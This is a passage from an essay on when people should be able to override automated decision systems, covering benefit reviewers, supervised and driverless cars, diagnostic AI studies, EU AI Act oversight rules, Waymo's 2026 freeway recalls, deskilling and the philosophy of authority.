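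| Program's errors in 100 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

The reviewer reduces errors if the program is wrong in more than about 9.5 percent of cases and increases them if it is wrong less often. She could therefore be useful when the office buys the program but start doing harm after a few software updates make it more accurate, even if her own work stays the same.

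Counting errors is enough only if all errors are equally harmful. If each of her corrections keeps a family from losing its home, and each of her mistakes delays a payment by a week, the office should keep her. In the example with 5 errors, a correction has to prevent more than twice as much harm as a spoiled decision causes for keeping her to reduce harm overall.

### Supervising a car that rarely fails

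The table assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert as errors become rarer. Sparrow and Howard expect drivers to become less alert as cars make fewer errors. People soon stop noticing things that don't matter to what they are doing, and the road hardly matters to someone whose car is 99.9 percent reliable. Trained pilots and paid test engineers can resist this to some extent, but ordinary commuters probably can't.

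A distracted person also needs time to understand what is happening. Sparrow and Howard cite research finding that this takes at least two seconds and sometimes more than 30. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 88 feet in two seconds and a quarter of a mile in 30. The delay may not matter when the car can give plenty of warning, such as before it leaves a freeway, but it matters a great deal when a child runs out from behind a parked car. Sparrow and Howard doubt that a remote operator would do better, because she would probably be responsible for several cars and would have had even less chance to follow the traffic around each one.

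Waymo's record suggests that a supervisor would have little to do. Its cars had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one in about 90 million. Someone who supervised a car for 40,000 miles a year would see such a crash about once in 2,260 years. They would see an injury crash of any kind about once in 37 years, and other drivers would have caused many of those. The monitors that the Minneapolis council wanted would have spent most of their careers waiting. If a monitor prevented the one injury crash of her career but caused another by grabbing the wheel when she shouldn't have, she would not have reduced the number of injury crashes. She could still be useful in other ways, such as moving a car that was blocking an ambulance.

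The cars that people supervise today are much less capable than Waymo's. They steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, warns in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that drivers overestimate these systems, rely on them too much and become more easily distracted, and that people have already died as a result. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation into one of these systems, Tesla's Autopilot. It had identified 211 crashes in which the car hit something ahead of it although an attentive driver would have had time to react. Fourteen people died in these crashes. Supervision can therefore fail with deadly results, but we can't tell from these figures how often it does, or whether the same people would have crashed less without Autopilot.

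Carmakers can make drivers pay attention by building cars that check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and her eyes on the road, and that slow to a stop if they aren't. Sparrow and Howard point out that such checks work only if owners can't bypass them. They also think buyers will reject these cars, because someone who has to watch the road all the time might as well drive.

### What happens when people and programs work together

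*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments that compared people, programs and combinations of the two on decisions that take longer than a fraction of a second. It measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. As in the table above, the combinations did better than either alone when people were the stronger partner, and worse than the program alone when the program was stronger.

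Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. They had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but still fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.52).

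The figure of 0.35 comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the program alone. Results varied widely, and the tasks included creative work as well as decisions. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because each is measured against whichever partner scored better, and in a small experiment that partner may just have been lucky. People in these experiments often used the program as an adviser, which gives them more control than an override does. The results are a good reason to doubt that adding a person always helps, but they can't show whether doctors' overrides help at a particular hospital.

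Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and programs divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. They warn that the finding was exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments. Still, it is some reason to give the person a separate job instead of having her check everything the program does.

### Doctors and diagnostic programs

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, while the others had only the references. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped, probably in part because the doctors didn't take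 its advice when it was right.

Doctors can also trust a program when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. They classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got only about 20 percent right, and very experienced ones about 45 percent. A radiologist who follows bad advice this often can't correct many of the program's errors.

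The most encouraging evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025). For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, a program estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. Screening with the program detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and took 44 percent fewer readings, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In a 2026 follow-up, cancers that appeared between screenings were also slightly rarer in the program's group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though the difference could be due to chance.

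This division of labor is well designed and was tested on real patients. However, the trial had no group in which the program decided alone, so it shows that radiologists do better with the program than without it, but not whether the program would do as well without radiologists.

The largest reported gap between doctors and a program comes from Microsoft. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), announced a study in the journal *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system doesn't get the whole case at once. It asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

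| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

In 2025, Microsoft reported scores of 85.5 percent for the system and 20 percent for 21 generalist physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the physicians had no textbooks, colleagues or feedback, all of which doctors normally rely on. In the 2026 study, physicians could use books and websites, which partly addresses this objection. These materials raised their score by 14 points but left a gap of 47 points. The physicians still worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists.

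All the cases were simulated, and the score was how often the system or physician reached the expected diagnosis. It did not measure whether a frightened patient would have given the system a full history, received the right treatment, or recovered. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently.

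The study didn't test overrides either, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how selective a doctor would have to be. MAI-DxO got about 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. If physicians' correct answers were spread evenly over the cases, a physician would be right in about 6 of those 17 and wrong in about 53 of the 83 that the system got right. To improve on the system, she would have to insist on her own view in the 6 cases and give way in nearly all of the 53, without knowing which were which. A specialist might manage this much better than a generalist. To find out whether overrides help, a hospital would have to randomly assign similar patients to the system alone or to the system with a doctor who may overrule it, and compare their outcomes.

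### What the person may know

The argument for override is good when the person has information that the program lacks. A nurse may notice that the scan on the screen belongs to the patient in the next bed. A benefits clerk may have a court order that nobody has entered into the system. They can correct the program without having better judgment than it does, and if they overrule it only for this kind of reason, they are unlikely to overturn many correct decisions.

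Unusual cases are another reason to keep the power to override. Suppose that 2 of the 100 benefits claims involve something rare, such as a family with income from three countries, and that the program gets one of those 2 wrong and 4 of the other 98. If the reviewer from the table could overrule it only in the two rare cases, the average number of errors would fall from 5 to about 4.6. If she could overrule it everywhere, the average would rise to 7. The gain from limited overrides is small, but it would matter a lot to families with unusual circumstances. However, unusual cases are hard to recognize in advance. If the reviewer treated a quarter of the claims as unusual, about 5.2 errors would remain, slightly more than the program makes alone.

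People also need some protection against designers who are too sure of their work. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual control. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The power to override is most useful when a machine fails in a way its makers never tested, and such failures are also the hardest to include in an error rate.

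How much time a person has makes a large difference to all of these arguments. Shneiderman notes that airbags and anti-lock brakes leave no time for anyone to intervene, so their makers have to get them right in advance. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor can often think about a recommendation, ask a colleague or look for more evidence. The case for override is therefore stronger for a cancer diagnosis than for emergency braking. (A patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on whether her refusals reduce errors.)

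### Who takes the blame

Many people want a human to make the final decision so that somebody can answer for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, worries that this person may be a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming an operator who had little real control protects the system and its makers.

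The Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 partly fits this description. Investigators found that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove, and relied on an operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had failed to do her job, but Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly and could have foreseen that supervisors would sometimes look away.

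In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants read about a car that killed a man and decided who was to blame. The car had a main driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and each driver could be a human or a program. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. A manufacturer could therefore gain some protection from criticism by putting a person in the car, even if that person prevented no crashes.

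The person held responsible for a crash doesn't have to be the one with the power to override. A law could make the robotaxi company pay for every crash its software causes and make a named executive certify each release. Victims could then hold responsible someone who had time to think and the authority to fix the software, which would be fairer than blaming a person who had two seconds to react.

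### Rules that require human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make things worse by giving agencies an excuse to use faulty algorithms. An agency can answer any complaint about an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

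Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before they put it into use. The public should then be able to review that justification. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let programs decide alone. If a program is acceptable only because officials are expected to catch its mistakes, and tests show that they don't, the agency should not use it. Agencies should bear this burden of proof, but the same test should apply to the existing system. Otherwise an office could reject a program that makes 5 errors in 100 cases and keep clerks who make 12, which would not protect applicants.

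The European Union has made human oversight a general legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and programs that decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
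- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

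The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for uses such as public benefits, and August 2, 2027, for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle safety law, but the Commission must take it into account when writing new rules for automated driving.

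If a European hospital forbade its doctors ever to overrule a diagnostic program, the ban would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. The article recognizes that people defer to machines too readily, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to show that overrides prevent more errors than they cause. Even if a supplier provided a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, the reviewer in the table would still increase the errors from 5 to 7. Regulators have some room to ask for evidence that overrides reduce errors, because the article requires oversight to be proportionate.

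### Narrower powers than a full override

Designers can give a person less than a full override and keep much of the benefit.

A robotaxi passenger who smells smoke or feels ill needs a stop button so she can get out, but she doesn't need to steer the car. If she stops it for no good reason, she usually loses only a few minutes, so the button can be worthwhile even if most people who press it are wrong. The car should choose where to stop, since a sudden halt on a railroad crossing could kill her. In medicine, a stop button is less reliably safe, because stopping an infusion of a vital drug may be as dangerous as giving too much.

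For slower decisions, the machine can allow a person a limited time to veto its choice. This is one level on a ten-level scale of automation from 1978, which Shneiderman reproduces but criticizes for treating every gain in automation as a loss of human control. A benefits office could give a clerk three days to object before a refusal took effect. The machine can also refer decisions to a person. Firlej and Taeihagh describe an American military directive that requires an autonomous weapon to end an attack or seek further human input if it can't complete the attack as its operators intended. A diagnostic program could likewise pass uncertain cases to a doctor, who would be more likely to pay attention to a few difficult scans than to hundreds of easy ones. This works only if the program can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, because the doctor would never see a case it wrongly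 treated as certain.

The roles can also be reversed, so that the person operates the machine and the machine blocks only dangerous acts. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether people and automation should share a task or trade it back and forth. Trading control requires a person to take over from the automation, possibly after becoming distracted while supervising it. A driver whose car brakes automatically only in an emergency has been driving all along, so she is less likely to have lost track of the traffic. Shneiderman's examples of this arrangement include breath-test interlocks and automatic speed control on trains.

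If a blocking system prevented nearly as many injuries as a driverless car, the case for banning human driving would mostly disappear. Current systems probably don't prevent that many. By the rough estimate given earlier, sober and alert drivers with automatic braking would have had about 24 serious crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with three for Waymo's cars. Better systems may close some of that gap, and carmakers could build them with much of the same software that driverless cars use.

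In hospitals and offices, an organization can keep the full override but require a reason for each use and check the results later. It only has to check the overrides, because a reviewer who agrees with the program doesn't change the decision. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides help as long as they correct more decisions than they make wrong. The reviewer in the first example made 6 overrides, and only 2 were right. If a hospital checked 100 overrides and found 33 right and 67 wrong, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital would have good grounds to limit the power. It could also sort the overrides by reason. Doctors might be right 80 percent of the time when they wrote "wrong patient's scan" and 30 percent when they wrote "clinical judgment". The hospital could then keep the override for the first reason and require a second opinion for the other.

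The people who check the overrides should not know which decision came from the program, or they may favor the program. They also need a way to establish the right answer, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis. If doctors have to give reasons for overriding the program, a tired doctor may let a bad decision stand to avoid the paperwork or a possible lawsuit. The hospital could look for this by checking a sample of the program's errors that nobody overruled.

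Müller and Gogoll's *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* leaves open whether a passenger in an autonomous car should always be able to take control in an emergency. For the reasons above, an emergency is a bad time to hand the car to someone who has been reading, and a button that brings it to a safe stop would usually serve her better. People who love driving need a different compromise, since they want to drive even when the machine would do it better. They might get more out of a car that they drive themselves and that intervenes only to prevent a crash. The ban that Müller and Gogoll defend applies only to regular traffic, so enthusiasts could still drive elsewhere. Whether they should be allowed to take such a car into regular traffic depends on how much extra danger remains for everyone else.

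## Shared failures and the ability to go back

An override lets a person correct one car or one diagnosis, but it is much less useful when a shared failure hits a whole fleet at once. Human drivers mostly fail separately. Although ice and public holidays cause many crashes on the same day, nothing makes a large share of a country's drivers steer into the wrong lane on the same afternoon. A bad update could do that to a fleet of cars, and so could an attacker who took over the system that sends updates.

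A ban on human driving increases this danger because it puts more people into self-driving vehicles that can fail together, and takes away the human drivers who could fill in if those vehicles had to stop.

### How bad a shared failure would have to be

Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and machines would kill 4,000, so switching would save 36,000 lives a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that kills D people. This fault would cause an expected 0.01 × D deaths a year, which would cancel the saving only if D were at least 3.6 million. The table gives the break-even point for other probabilities.

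| Yearly chance of a shared fault | Deaths that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 million |
| 1% | 3.6 million |
| 10% | 360,000 |
| 50% | 72,000 |

Cars could hardly kill 3.6 million people at once. Americans drive 3,026 billion miles a year, which at an average of 30 miles per hour puts about 11.5 million vehicles on the road at any moment, and perhaps 23 million at rush hour. About one in six of the vehicles on the road at rush hour would have to kill someone before anybody stopped them. If one in a thousand did, 23,000 people would die. That would be a catastrophe, but if it had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it would add only 230 expected deaths a year.

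A ban saves fewer lives than this example suggests, because many people would switch without one. If machines already drove 90 percent of miles, there would be 0.9 × 4,000 + 0.1 × 40,000 = 7,600 deaths a year, and a ban would prevent 3,600 of them. If a shared failure had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the ban would have to make it 360,000 deaths worse to cancel that benefit, which is still hard to imagine with cars.

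The 1 percent is the least supported number in this calculation. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for miles, a country would need about 300 years without such a fault to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance is no higher than 1 percent. Waymo's 271.3 million miles can't replace those years. A thousand cars running the same release on the same day provide good evidence about ordinary crashes, but if the release has a fault triggered by a particular date or signal, none of the cars will show it until that moment, and then they will all fail together.

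Deaths that come all at once may also be worse than the same number spread over a year. Hospitals can treat the victims of ordinary crashes because only a few arrive at a time. After a shared failure, many injured people would die waiting for an ambulance or a surgeon. A country might reasonably pay extra to avoid that, just as a family pays more for fire insurance than it expects to lose in fires. But if it refused the machines altogether, many more people would die overall. In an average century, human drivers would kill 4 million people in this example, while the machines would kill 400,000 plus the victims of one disaster. Spending money to prevent a shared failure is therefore a better response to the danger than keeping human drivers.

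That answer depends on the damage from cars being limited. A runaway fleet stops when the cars crash, run out of power or receive a working command to park, and the country can then go back to human driving. If software decided whether to launch nuclear weapons, one fault might kill 360 million people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of such a fault each year would cancel out the benefit of saving 36,000 lives a year, and ruling out that chance would take about 30,000 years without a fault. If the damage has no upper limit, the expected total depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure, and any survivors may be unable to undo the decision. In that case, a good record in everyday use is a very weak reason to remove human control.

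Medicine falls between these cases because a shared fault there can go unnoticed. Suppose one program reads 40 million mammograms a year and should find 200,000 cancers. If an update made it miss a tenth of these cancers, 20,000 women a year would get a false all-clear, and doctors might not suspect the program until the tumors grew large enough to feel.

### Faults that reached a whole fleet

Minor shared failures are already common. When a carmaker recalls cars for a bad part, often only some of them have it. But Waymo estimated that every vehicle had the defect in two of its recalls, which covered 1,212 vehicles (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025) and 3,871 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

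The same connection that spreads a fault also lets a company repair every car within days, which no one can do for human drivers. But a faulty repair can reach every car too. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo updated all of the affected cars, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are now asking whether that update failed, since most of the violations came after it.

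Sometimes a company has no repair ready. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While engineers worked on a remedy, Waymo changed the cars' maps and kept them out of more bad weather. NHTSA says every affected car had these limits by April 20, 2026. If those cars had been the only legal way to travel, people would have been stranded in storms, including some who urgently needed to leave.

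An outage elsewhere can also stop a fleet. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at intersections. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff couldn't respond quickly enough. Waymo had enough staff for an ordinary day, when requests arrive separately.

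In larger computer systems, a bad update can do damage quickly or go unnoticed for months. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) describes a software change that ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. On November 12, 2026, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity exposed a hidden bug in it, and more than 80 percent of the servers in a key gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because its laboratories used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic. A city that tried out a fleet for three months without trouble could miss a fault in the same way.

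The risk of deliberate attacks is harder to estimate, because an attacker chooses what fails and when. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Those cars still had drivers, who could at least try to steer to the side of the road.

### Why Waymo left the freeways

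Waymo's July 2026 recall report lists six times in April when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19 but continued to operate on surface streets, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It installed new software on the whole fleet between June 16 and June 29 and began returning to freeways on June 25. Bay Area passengers had to wait until about the end of July, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

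The new software didn't solve the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the cars again on November 6, and a few days later three of them entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places that incident on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to November 5, before the update. In the same period, another Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

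On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after Waymo's earlier corrections.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19, the company filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars not staying stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other was for cars entering closed lanes, which had happened 11 times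 by then. As of November 28, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane fault, and its cars were still off the freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Potter reports that the DMV has set no timeline and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Claims Journal reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in injury statistics, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The DMV acted on a series of near misses, which seems reasonable when the same mistake returns after two corrections and endangers people on foot beside fast traffic. The near misses don't show that the cars were worse than human drivers on freeways. About 900 people a year die in American road work zones, nearly all of them in crashes that involve human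 drivers, and nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

### The same order under a ban on human driving

The DMV's order moved robotaxi passengers onto surface streets, which made their trips slower, while everyone else kept driving on the freeways. If the state had already banned human driving on freeways, the DMV would have had to either leave a hazard next to road workers or close the freeways to cars. If freeways carried a third of a region's traffic, closing them would have pushed 50% more traffic onto the other streets.

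Officials would have had some choices in between, such as postponing road work, blocking closed lanes with heavy trucks instead of cones, or setting a low speed limit near construction. But these measures are hard to keep up for long, and Waymo's first withdrawal lasted more than five weeks, or about ten in the Bay Area. A city that depends on one fleet would therefore need a substitute that could run for months.

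American air travel had a similar problem in the same month. When outages disrupted communications and radar, the Federal Aviation Administration held departing flights on the ground, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says It Has No Indication Its Services Were Linked to FAA* (2026). That kept passengers safe from midair collisions. Parking every car would also prevent crashes, but a city can't do without cars for long because nurses have to get to work and patients have to get to the hospital.

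A ban on human driving would therefore weaken the regulator just when a fault in the fleet could hurt the most people. The DMV could act on near misses because a suspension caused little disruption. An official who knew a suspension would leave millions of people without transport would probably wait for stronger evidence, possibly until someone died.

### Whether people could still do the work

Lifting a ban in an emergency would help only if people could still do the task well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers introduced a program that points out possible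 growths during colonoscopies. From then on, doctors used it for some patients and not others, depending on the date of the examination.

The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the program, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes it more worrying that a few months with the program might have affected them.

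However, nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with the program or never to see it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centers recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the program, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With the program, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, although that gap could be chance. If the doctors had only lost skill, we might expect the program to make up for more of the loss. Three months is too short to show whether the drop lasted or whether practice would have reversed it.

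Even if the whole drop was a loss of skill, the program could still be good for patients. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomized trials and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44 percent of patients when they used such programs and 36 percent when they didn't. If a program raises detection by 8 points when it works, and the loss of skill lowers it by 6 points when it doesn't, patients are better off on average unless the program is unavailable more than 57 percent of the time. The true gain may be smaller, because doctors who used the program for only some patients in the trials may already have lost some skill at working without it.

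A later experiment gives firmer evidence on a related problem, that people may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The experiment covered one short task and provides no evidence about experienced doctors, but it suggests that a hospital should worry about its trainees at least as much as its senior staff.

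The same is probably true of driving. Many adults could drive again after a year as passengers, although badly at first. But ten years after a ban in a country that licenses drivers at 16, nobody under 26 would have driven legally on a public road. If the state then lifted the ban in an emergency, it would put millions of out-of-practice or untrained drivers on the road at once, and they would crash more often than human drivers did before the ban.

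### What a reversible mandate needs

These cases suggest six safeguards, each of which costs money, time or lives.

A country can ban human driving in one district first and extend the ban only if the results are good, so that an early fault reaches fewer people. But if the machines work, more people die during the delay. In the example where machines already drive 90 percent of miles, a national ban saves another 3,600 lives a year. If the country extended the ban evenly over ten years, the average place would wait five years, and about 18,000 more people would die than under an immediate national ban. Companies can also stage software updates by sending each one to a few cars first, but this delays urgent repairs and wouldn't catch a fault like Microsoft's, which appeared only under heavy load.

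**Splitting the cars evenly between two suppliers** keeps half of them running if one supplier has a shared failure. If each supplier has an independent 1 percent yearly chance of such a failure, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 2 percent, but each failure does half the damage, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. Both would fail in only one year in 10,000. Passengers turned away by one supplier can also use the other. But the two systems aren't independent if they depend on the same maps, chips or phone network. Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so two versions from one company don't count as two suppliers. The second company may also be less safe. If its cars killed twice as many people per mile, yearly deaths in the first example would rise from 4,000 to 6,000.

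Returning to human control requires people who can still do the task. A city that relies on self-driving cars would need enough practiced drivers for ambulances, buses and essential deliveries, and vehicles they can steer, but not every commuter would need to stay in practice. If a city of a million people paid 2,000 reserve drivers $3,000 a year to train, the training would come to $6 a year per resident, not counting the vehicles. In a hospital, doctors could stay in practice by reading a random tenth of scans before seeing the program's answer. Patients would lose little, because the program would still check those scans. The hospital would pay for the extra working time, but regularly comparing the two readings might also reveal an unnoticed fault in the program.

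A rule that required companies to report only crashes would not have covered any of Waymo's 11 entries into closed lanes. Companies should have to report every dangerous mistake, including near misses, with the software version involved and the miles driven, so that officials can see whether a correction worked. Public trackers are useful but not enough. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry on Waymo's June recall, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), is an AI-generated summary. Reporting takes staff time and may make an honest company look worse than a rival that hides its mistakes. Officials would therefore also have to inspect the cars' records to find mistakes that companies hide.

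A mandate could expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. Legislators would then have to look at the evidence again, instead of leaving the rule in place because nobody had time to repeal it. The expiry date has to come while going back is still possible. If a country banned only the sale of new human-driven cars, and cars lasted about 23 years, nearly 80 percent of cars would still have steering wheels after five years, but few would after twenty. However, an expiry date makes investment riskier, and a good rule could lapse because of a political deadlock unrelated to safety.

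**A named body should be able to suspend the system.** California's order worked because the DMV controlled Waymo's permit and could change it without first proving that anyone had been hurt. If human driving were banned, the suspending body would also need the power to let people drive again on the day it suspended the machines, because otherwise a suspension would stop traffic. It would need engineers who don't depend on the company for their information, and a duty to publish its reasons. If it suspended every machine in the first example for a month and people drove instead, about 3,000 more people would die, so it should suspend only the smallest part of the system that contains the fault, such as one software version or freeway driving.

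## Whether better performance gives a right to decide

Somebody has to hold the power to suspend a fleet of cars or ban human driving, whether that is a council, a court, a government department or the company that built the cars. Any of them might decide well, but that doesn't give them the right to decide. If a neighbor knew more about nutrition than you and locked your refrigerator, you could object even if your health improved.

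The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority gives them reasons to act. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers have a duty to obey it even if they think 60 would be safe. Waymo's record is good evidence about which braking decisions prevent injuries, but a mandate needs practical authority, and its supporters have to explain where that authority comes from.

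### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), defends an influential explanation, which he calls the service conception. Authority is legitimate, on this view, when it helps the people it binds to do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

1. A person acts better on her own reasons by following the directive than by relying on her own judgment.
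2. On this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
3. Whoever issues the directive has tried to weigh the reasons that apply to the people it binds.

A directive that meets these conditions replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. For example, a driver who treats the speed limit as just one consideration in choosing a speed has not accepted its authority.

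Accuracy helps to meet the first condition but not the second, so Raz's account gives different answers for braking, medical treatment and voting.

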